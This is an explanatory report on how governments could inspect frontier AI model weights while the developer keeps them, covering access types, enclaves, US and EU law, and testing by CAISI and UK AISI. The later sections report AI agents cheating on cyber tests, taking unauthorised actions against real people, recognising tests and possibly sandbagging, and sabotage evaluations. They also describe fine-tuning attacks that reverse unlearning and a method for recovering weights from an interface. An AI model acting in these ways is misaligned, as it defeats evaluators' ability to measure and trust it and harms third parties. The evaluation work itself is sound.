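# Government inspection of AI model weights that stay in the developer's custody

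## What model weights are and what it means to inspect them

In a government inspection of AI model weights, a state, or someone acting on its behalf, examines the trained numbers that determine what an AI model does. The models at issue are frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Most of their developers in the United States keep the weights secret. A government may want to know whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. It can question the model and read the answers, as any customer does. To look inside the model, it can demand a copy of the weights or examine them where the developer keeps them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is largely responsible for the testing.

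### The weights and their size

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the calculation in a layer is multiplication by large tables of numbers. The numbers in these tables are the weights, also called parameters. The developer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, and a training program sets the weights automatically by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the predictions. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet policy agency, describes weights as numerical values that the model has learned during training. A single weight means nothing by itself, and the model consists of all the weights together with a description of how the layers connect (the architecture).

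The storage a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Developers of secret models rarely publish these figures, but the figures for open-weight models, which anyone may download, fit this calculation. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the Chinese model GLM-4.7 with 355 billion parameters in a file of about 362 gigabytes, or just over one byte per parameter. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter.

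A file of that size fits on one portable drive, but running the model takes more equipment. In *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026) simulated Kimi K3 and three other models on 32 AI chips. An even split of the largest weight file put about 49 gigabytes on each chip. A state could easily afford that equipment, though it would be a serious expense for a hobbyist.

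### Why nobody can recall a copy

The research organisation RAND (2024) considered weights the most important thing to guard because they are the product of everything expensive in AI development. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these expenses and needs only the architecture, which may be inferable from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

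Theft of a file also differs from theft of an object because the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Further copies cost almost nothing to make. According to NTIA, developers who publish their weights can no longer withdraw access or see what users do, and taking the file down from a website does not remove the copies people already have. The same is true of stolen weights, and anyone who has a copy can also train away the model's refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry risks like those of open-weight models, potentially with none of the mitigations, and reputation and commercial interest would not restrain the people who hold them.

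The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The news stories it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two statements are compatible because both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Leaks of this kind are more relevant than break-ins to a debate about giving copies to a government.

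### Access and custody

Two questions get tangled in almost every discussion of inspection: what an examiner can do with a model, and who has custody of it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares an auditor who can only query a model to one who may only crash-test a car, and an auditor who has the weights to one who may also inspect every component. Query access means sending inputs and reading outputs. An official tester may get a fuller form of it than the public does. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count as query access a version of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests, and the option of switching off the safety filters around it. Outside evaluators often get no more than query access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026)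 treats an external regulator as the typical case of an investigator who sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and who depends on the model's holder for the rest.

Weight-level access lets an examiner work with the model's internals. The examiner can read activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers produce as the model processes an input. The examiner can also compute gradients, which measure how much a result would change if a given weight or part of the input changed very slightly. A third option is fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, which can bring out abilities that the developer has trained the model not to show.

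The car comparison leaves out custody, which is control over where the weights are stored, who can access them and what anyone may copy out. Deep access need not involve custody, but some of the literature defines it as if it did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, for example, defines its fullest grade of access as "possession of the model's internals".

A commercial product shows that the assumption is wrong. OpenAI has long let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, one of the models behind the early ChatGPT. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, OpenAI's computers train the model further on them, and the customer then sends queries to the altered model. The customer never receives the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses this service as its example of a procedure that works on a model's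 parameters remotely.

Reading internal activity can work the same way. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a research service that keeps large models on its own servers. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, marking the points in the network whose activations or gradients they want to examine, and sends it to the server to run. The models on that service are open-weight, but the method does not depend on the weights being public.

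Casper and colleagues call the general case "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner may run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They compare it, technique by technique, with full access to the weights, and list copying as the only difference. Both allow gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning.

An interface that gives enough access for serious inspection can leak the weights through its outputs. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of *d* numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce *y* = *Wx*. An examiner who can read *x* and *y* exactly for *d* linearly independent inputs can arrange the readings as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*, and solve for *W* = *YX*⁻¹. Kimi K3's attention layers work on lists of 7,168 numbers, so 7,168 suitable readings would in theory be enough to recover one such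 table, though the model has a great many.

Casper and colleagues warn of this sort of reconstruction. They want developers to be able to object to a particular request and have someone else decide, and they say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem. Charnock and colleagues add that even the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens can reveal details of its architecture. Limits on output volume help, because an examiner cannot recover more information than the interface releases, and a terabyte would be hard to release unnoticed.

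### Taking a copy, or inspecting in place

In a compelled transfer, one of the main legal options, the government legally requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. The developer keeps its own copy, so two organisations then have custody of a complete set, and either can lose control of its copy.

In an in-custody inspection, the government or someone acting for it examines the weights, which never leave systems the developer controls. Those systems may well be in a cloud company's data centre, because custody depends on who decides what happens to the file.

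Inspectors can do this work on site or remotely. For on-site inspection, Casper and colleagues propose a secure research environment at the developer's premises, where auditors could use the weights without restriction but would leave without a copy. Their precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues expect on-site access to be more flexible than a remote connection and less likely to leak the model, but auditors have to be there in person.

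In the remote form, inspectors connect to the developer's servers through an interface like the ones described above. In one variant, they get unrestricted access to a mock model, write their tests against it, and submit the tests to be run on the real model. This helps protect the weights, but if the developer runs the tests, the inspectors have to trust that the results came from the real model.

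### Two meanings of "enclave"

Proposals for inspection often call for a "secure enclave", a phrase that covers two quite different things. Both involve a closed environment that the weights cannot leave.

In the older sense, an enclave is a guarded room or an isolated network. A US government definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, describes connected information systems under "a single authority and security policy". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "clean rooms" for something similar, isolated digital environments where people can analyse sensitive material with less risk of exposure. The operator of an enclave of this kind can generally see what happens inside and change the rules. The enclave can be on either side's premises, so the term alone does not establish who has custody.

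A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that no software can read out, so even the company that runs the computer cannot read the contents. The chip can also provide attestation, a signed statement that identifies the software running inside. According to the paper, the enclave's protection holds as long as the software inside has no security flaws and the operator and the chip's manufacturer do not collude.

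An enclave is meant to let two parties that distrust each other put their secrets into the same machine. In an early trial, which *Double Blind Evals* dates to 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute put a set of biology questions into an enclave and Anthropic put in a model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that both were public stand-ins, and that the model was GPT-2, which is small and old. The trial still kept the questions hidden from the company and the weights hidden from the government, as a real case would. Trask and colleagues have since done the same with a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a benchmark whose questions are private.

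A law that required a "secure enclave" without defining it could therefore mean either a locked room in the developer's office or a particular mode of a particular chip, and these require trusting different people.

### Attack surface, and four arrangements

Much of the argument over copies concerns attack surface. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For model weights, these are the people, machines, connections and copies through which someone could obtain the file. A compelled transfer adds a second set of all of these. In-custody inspection adds no lasting copy, but it still enlarges the attack surface by adding inspectors and, when they work remotely, a connection for them to use.

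The table groups the main proposals into four arrangements. "Queries only" and "in-custody inspection" have the same custody entry but differ in access. The hardware enclave is the hardest to classify because a temporary copy of the weights goes into a machine that someone else may own, in a form the machine's owner cannot read.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results |
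|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The developer | The government sends the inputs; the developer's servers run the model | The government; the developer too, unless it agrees not to keep records |
| In-custody inspection | The developer | Government inspectors, on site or remotely, on systems the developer controls | The government; the developer can usually watch |
| Hardware enclave | The developer, plus a temporary encrypted copy inside the enclave | Software that both sides have approved | Whoever the two sides agree on; in *Double Blind Evals*, the evaluator gets overall scores |
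| Government copy | The developer and the government, one copy each | The government, on its own machines | The government, which decides what to share |

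## Whether current laws and bills ask for copies or for access

No federal statute routinely requires American frontier developers to accept any of these four arrangements. CAISI tests models before release under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. Since September 2025, members of Congress, the White House and at least one developer have drawn up terms on which the government, or auditors who report to it, could examine frontier models. The texts differ on whether the weights would have to leave the developer. The bill that most clearly entitles the government to a copy of the weights has no provision for protecting that copy.

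### A bill that lists the weights

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy, which also oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to test any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The programme would offer classified testing, including attacks by red teams (testers who act as malicious users).

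Section 4 requires each developer of such a model to take part and to "provide to the Secretary, on request," the materials and information the programme needs. These may include the model's code, training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". A developer that does not comply is prohibited from deploying the model and faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

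The bill does not define "provide", so a developer could arguably comply by giving inspectors a room and a terminal instead of a file. The duty extends only to what is "necessary to carry out the program", and testers do not need a copy if they can run every procedure on the developer's own machines, as Casper and colleagues think possible. The words "may include" also allow the Secretary to request less than everything on the list.

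The wording elsewhere in the bill counts against this reading. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing or selling a system, or otherwise providing access to it, "outside the custody of the developer". Section 4 mentions neither access nor custody and requires the developer to provide the materials themselves. Courts often presume that a change of wording within one statute is deliberate. The weights also appear in a list with code, data and technical details, which companies ordinarily hand over as files.

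The Energy Secretary decides what to request, and the bill sets out no procedure for contesting a request. The Secretary could choose to inspect the weights in place, but would probably have the stronger legal argument if he or she demanded a copy. A company that offered inspection in a locked room instead would risk penalties of at least $1 million a day if its reading of the bill were wrong.

The bill has no clause on protecting what developers hand over. It does not specify where the department would keep the weights, who could open them, whether contractors could have them, or when the department would have to delete them. It also does not require the department to tell a developer about a breach. The programme would help outside parties carry out classified assessments, which could give people outside the department access to the material. The programme would end after seven years unless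 Congress renewed it, and the bill has no provision for any weights the department had collected by then.

Other federal law would fill part of this gap, since an official who leaks a trade secret can face prosecution, but prosecution can't retrieve leaked weights. The Secretary could write strict storage rules, but the bill would require a developer to hand over the weights whether or not such rules existed.

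The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, and it has not become law.

### Private auditors on the developer's premises

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave the examining to private organisations, which developers would hire and which would give their findings to the government. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

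The bill has two layers of examination. Section 4(c) applies to any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. These developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The auditor gets timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for the job. Section 4(c)(1) lets the developer impose "restrictions on note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to work on its premises. So even if the auditor needs the weights, the developer can keep them where they are. This is close to the on-site arrangement that Casper and colleagues proposed.

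Section 5 applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. Each must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which is harder than checking whether the company follows its own rules. Under section 5(e), the assessor gets access on request to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. A company that withholds access faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

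The security terms in section 5(e) limit the developer more than those in section 4(c)(1). Protocols under section 5(e) must be "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". Section 4(c)(1) also accepts cybersecurity and national security as grounds for restrictions. Section 5(e) omits both grounds and does not mention on-premises review or a ban on copying. A developer that wanted to stop an assessor from taking the weights away would have to defend that restriction as protection for a trade secret.

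A developer should have little difficulty justifying a ban on copying, because the weights of a closed model are about as clear a trade secret as a company can have, and the assessor can still run tests without a copy. Disputes seem likelier over conditions that slow the work, such as a shortage of computing power or a company employee watching every session. The bill gives the assessor some limited help with these, because its report must describe any material limit on its access and goes to the Under Secretary at the same time as to the developer.

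It is less clear whether either kind of examiner would get access to the weights, since the access clauses do not mention them. Both examiners would review the company's framework and conduct, and they could do much of that work from documents and interviews. An assessor who wanted to fine-tune the model, for example to test whether a safeguard survives further training, would have to show that this was "reasonably necessary". The Under Secretary could settle the question in the rules the bill requires on minimum standards for assessments.

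Section 9 does mention weights. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to provide access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code" for outside assessments of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets. A state therefore could not require more access if the federal rules gave assessors too little.

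### What officials could do themselves

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive several kinds of reports. Assessors would report at least every six months, and officials could obtain the unredacted versions. Developers would send a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, and would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including theft of weights. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding, but a licensed private assessor would carry it out.

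Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines the catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order, which can come before a full finding, lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

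The bill does not let officials enter a developer's premises, query an unreleased model or take its weights. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model that no official had a right to examine. Where the department has published methods for judging such risks, section 8 requires a technical assessment that applies them, but it gives no one in the department the access needed to carry it out. Officials would have to rely on an assessor's evidence or on what the developer had agreed to show CAISI.

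Section 5(n) comes closest to giving the government a right of inspection. It entitles the Under Secretary and the Attorney General to "access to the unredacted assessment report and supporting materials". Counting the model itself as supporting material would stretch the phrase. An official might also argue that the phrase covers an assessor's extracts from the weights, but this would succeed only if the developer had let the assessor keep them, which a worried developer could forbid from the start.

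According to LegiScan, the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and the September record shows no further action.

### Drafts in the Senate and from Anthropic

Meanwhile, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was preparing a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The draft was not public. Days later, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer could presumably meet such a request with documents and test results, without giving the government a copy of the model.

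Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by the end of September and that it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

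Anthropic then proposed a draft bill, which it had been circulating in confidence. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny summarised Politico's report in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, would do the examining, and the government would receive their findings. The developer could pay the evaluators so long as the payment did not depend on the results. They would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

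The government's power to act on such a finding would be narrower than in the House bill. It could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Commerce Secretary issue the order, and courts review it afterwards. The judge in Washington would want evidence, which would have to come largely from evaluators paid by the developer.

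In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising a revision, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). However, Anthropic and the sponsors of the House bill differ little on custody, since both would put private examiners between the government and the model.

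Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A regulator's right of access in Europe

Unlike both American drafts, the European Union's AI Act gives a public regulator the right to evaluate a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, do this itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can use this power when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate Europe-wide risks from the most capable models. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

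Under Article 92, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another, so the first method listed is remote querying. "Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover a session on the developer's own servers in which experts read activations or fine-tune the model. The article does not mention weights, though the Act does elsewhere, in an exemption for developers who publish them. Source code, the program that trains or runs the model, is separate from the weights, and a regulator could read all of it without holding them.

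A demand for a copy of the weights would therefore be hard to justify under the wording of Article 92. The article requires the Commission to give reasons for each request, so the Commission would have to argue that possession is a form of access and that no lesser form would be enough. The article also applies to developers outside Europe, because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the European market.

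### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

The White House has gone further than Congress in practice, though it has had to rely on consent. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order concerns models with advanced hacking and cyber defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which of them count as covered frontier models.

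Under section 3(b)(ii), officials were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Access would be subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

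"Access" here could describe any of the four arrangements. The mention of insider risk (the danger that someone with permission to use a system will steal from it or leak) doesn't settle which one, because it could apply to officials who hold something worth stealing or to an inspector at a terminal in the developer's building. The contrast with S. 2938 is more telling. That bill would compel developers to take part and promises them no protection. Developers can walk away from a voluntary framework, so the government has a reason to offer them decent terms.

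The framework is not public. The fullest account is Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which drew on people briefed at White House meetings with the industry in August. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term, and it excludes open models. During a 30-day review before release, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opened them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

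The Axios report does not make clear whether the high-security environment belongs to the government or the developer. If it belongs to the government, the framework amounts to a government copy for the length of the review. Otherwise, it is in-custody inspection with stricter security. The line about employees is also ambiguous, since it could refer to government staff or to the developer's own staff, who would then lose access to their model for a month. The mention of storing the models slightly favors the reading that the file moves somewhere new, but this is weak evidence, because the government might also want a developer to tighten its existing storage.

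Whether a law asks for copies or for access matters a good deal for the risk of theft, because a government copy would create a second place from which the weights could be stolen. The trustworthiness of a log also depends on who runs the machine that writes it.

Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. As the title suggests, he doubts that the arrangement is as voluntary as the order makes it sound. His open questions include which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

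### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act might let a president demand weights without new legislation. The act dates from the Korean War and gives the president wide authority to direct private industry for national defence. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which did not want its model Claude used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. The dispute was about using the model rather than inspecting it, but it raised the legal question of how much of a model the government can compel a company to supply, which also applies to weights.

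Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between the powers in Title I of the Act. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, a power it uses regularly and nobody disputes. It can also compel a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president thinks necessary. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that federal agencies believe they can force a company to supply things it does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks the Act should be explicit about this if Congress intended it.

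Rozenshtein therefore thinks much depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. Claude without the contractual limits on its use could be either. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk", though Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restraints looks much more like a demand for a new product, and would also raise free-speech questions.

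Rozenshtein does not discuss a demand for model weights, but his test also applies to one. The weights already exist, so handing them over requires none of the work that retraining would. But Anthropic sells customers the use of Claude, not its weights, and federal regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government would do better to rely on its allocation authority, where the statute's language is broadest and the precedents are fewest. A demand for weights would probably be harder to defend than a demand for looser contract terms and easier to defend than forced retraining.

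The usual way to fight such an order would also work badly for weights. Because refusal can bring criminal penalties, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take days. Although a company that wins can resume its old contract terms, it could not be confident that no other copies of its weights existed after it took one back. It would therefore need the court's order before complying, and would risk prosecution while it waited.

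Title VII of the Act gives the government milder powers. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering power to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. His order, since rescinded, left the weight files with the companies. Title VII also lets the president inspect a company's premises and property where that is necessary to administer the Act. This is perhaps the closest current federal law comes to compulsory inspection of weights in the developer's custody, but the inspection has to serve the purposes of the Act, and general safety testing might not qualify.

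The FRONTIER Act would probably leave all these routes available. Section 8 would make the Act's emergency orders the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A demand for a copy does not in itself restrict the developer's use of the model, so the section would not obviously forbid it.

Phillips reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026) that in September Trump was still citing the Defense Production Act as a tool he could use against AI threats, while experts warned that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models. Most of the Act's powers were originally due to expire on 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's stopgap funding bill (2026) moved the date to 11 December and became law at the start of September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense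 Production Starts*. A separate House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). On 7 December, Cohen reported in *BGOV Budget* (2026) that negotiators still had no deal on government funding. The powers that Hegseth had threatened to use would lapse in four days unless Congress extended them.

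## The case for testing through queries, and what access to the weights adds

Two government bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), already test frontier models by agreement with the developers while Congress debates who should examine them. Judging by their published accounts, both rely mainly on queries, so anyone arguing for deeper government access has to show what queries miss.

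### How the two institutes test models

CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure shows how routine the testing has become, but CAISI gave no breakdown that would help readers judge how thorough it is. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

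Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. When a released model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns that its refusal training or filters worked on that attempt, but not whether the model could give a correct explanation without them. The tester can measure that ability on a version without safeguards, then use the released version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get around.

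AISI wanted the same thing in 2024. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its requirements, which include a "helpful-only" version without refusal training, safeguards that can be switched on and off, and access to a fine-tuning interface. Fine-tuning goes beyond queries, so even an institute that tests mostly by querying has not treated queries as enough. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown both institutes several versions of their safety filters, with the filters' scores and known weaknesses.

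Some of AISI's tests are sets of questions, but many recent ones give the model tools and a task. In its cyber tests, the model attacks a simulated network. UK AISI reported that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the multi-step simulations. AISI and CAISI also ran joint cyber tests on Kimi K3 and found that it trails the leading closed American models. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but because the tests work through inputs and outputs, the institutes can compare it with models whose weights they have never had.

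Other tests look for bad behaviour rather than dangerous skill. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a research assistant inside an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They could read the full chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI has since run an expanded version of the test on pre-release snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

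### Why queries may be enough

People who misuse a closed model can only query it. A government tester who has a helpful-only version with the filters off can do more than any of them. If expert testers cannot get real help with a weapon from the unprotected model, an amateur using the protected one probably won't either. On this view, no user will ever exploit an ability that no query can bring out, so a government has little reason to look for it inside the network.

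Queries are also quick and need little preparation, which matters because developers give outside testers little time. One company told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), that its longest continuous period of pre-release access was between two and three weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester can run prepared questions in that time, but would struggle to build and check new tools for reading a model's internals.

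Querying exposes little of the developer's property, since the weights stay where they are and the tester sees mostly text. It can still cause harm. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents it was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The danger came from giving a capable model tools, so an examiner with the weights would have had the same problem.

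Query testing can turn up things nobody set out to look for. AISI found that all five models it checked for cheating broke the rules of its cyber tests, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found this in records of what the models did, without looking inside them.

A developer can refuse to allow testing. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This is a weakness of voluntary agreements in general, since a company that refuses queries is unlikely to offer access to its gradients.

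The argument from misuse has two gaps, though. A tester with three weeks has to anticipate what millions of users will find over months, and can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The model's worst behaviour may therefore be worse than anything the tester finds.

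The argument also assumes that a model performs as well in a test as it does elsewhere. A model that does worse on purpose is *sandbagging*. To sandbag only in tests, it has to recognise them, which is plausible. In April 2026 UK AISI described an AI agent, running in one of its closed test environments, that had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

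### What fine-tuning brings out

An examiner can use fine-tuning to check whether a model scored low on a biology test because it lacks the knowledge. The examiner trains the model briefly on a few examples and runs the test again. A model cannot learn much biology from a few examples, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the knowledge.

Che and colleagues measured how much more testers can learn with access to a model's weights than through clever prompting. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge and leave everything else intact. They saved each version at eight stages and added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65 models. They attacked every model in eleven ways, five that changed only the input and six that altered the model's activations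 or weights.

They used a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, on which guessing gets about 25 per cent. The original model scored 70 per cent, which fell to 26 after the most successful unlearning method. The best input attack raised the score to 28 per cent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66. An examiner who could only vary the input would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

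The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The team's AISI members then ran one of the institute's own input attacks, which the other researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60. Fine-tuning also took little data and training, with each run using at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights.

Some of the training texts were biology papers, so fine-tuning could have put some of the knowledge back rather than uncovering it, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the effect. A single update on 64 examples teaches a model very little, yet it raised the score by more than 25 percentage points with six of the eight unlearning methods.

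The result's meaning is less clear for a closed frontier model. Customers can't alter the weights unless the developer sells fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned score may overstate what they could do. The score is much closer to the real risk from a thief or from anyone who downloads an open-weight model. It can also help predict how a model would respond to prompts that nobody has found yet. When Che and colleagues predicted how each model would fare against its worst input attack, adding tampering results to the results of other input attacks raised the correlation with the true outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest gain.

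Later work has taken the same approach. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks of this kind in one toolkit that tests an altered model for harmful compliance and general ability. Testing both makes sense because a model that tampering has broken can look safe. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but not necessarily against someone who fine-tuned the model afterwards.

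### Probes, noise and gradients

Some methods read the model's internals instead of retraining it. One uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The examiner tells the model to play an honest character and then a dishonest one, has it process true and false statements in each role, and records the activations *a* at one layer. The examiner then uses a program to find a list of numbers *w* for which the score *w* · *a* tends to be high in the dishonest cases and low in the honest ones, and applies *w* to the activations from a real test. A high score hints that something in the network resembles deception, but the strength of this evidence depends on whether the pattern carries over from the made-up cases to the real one.

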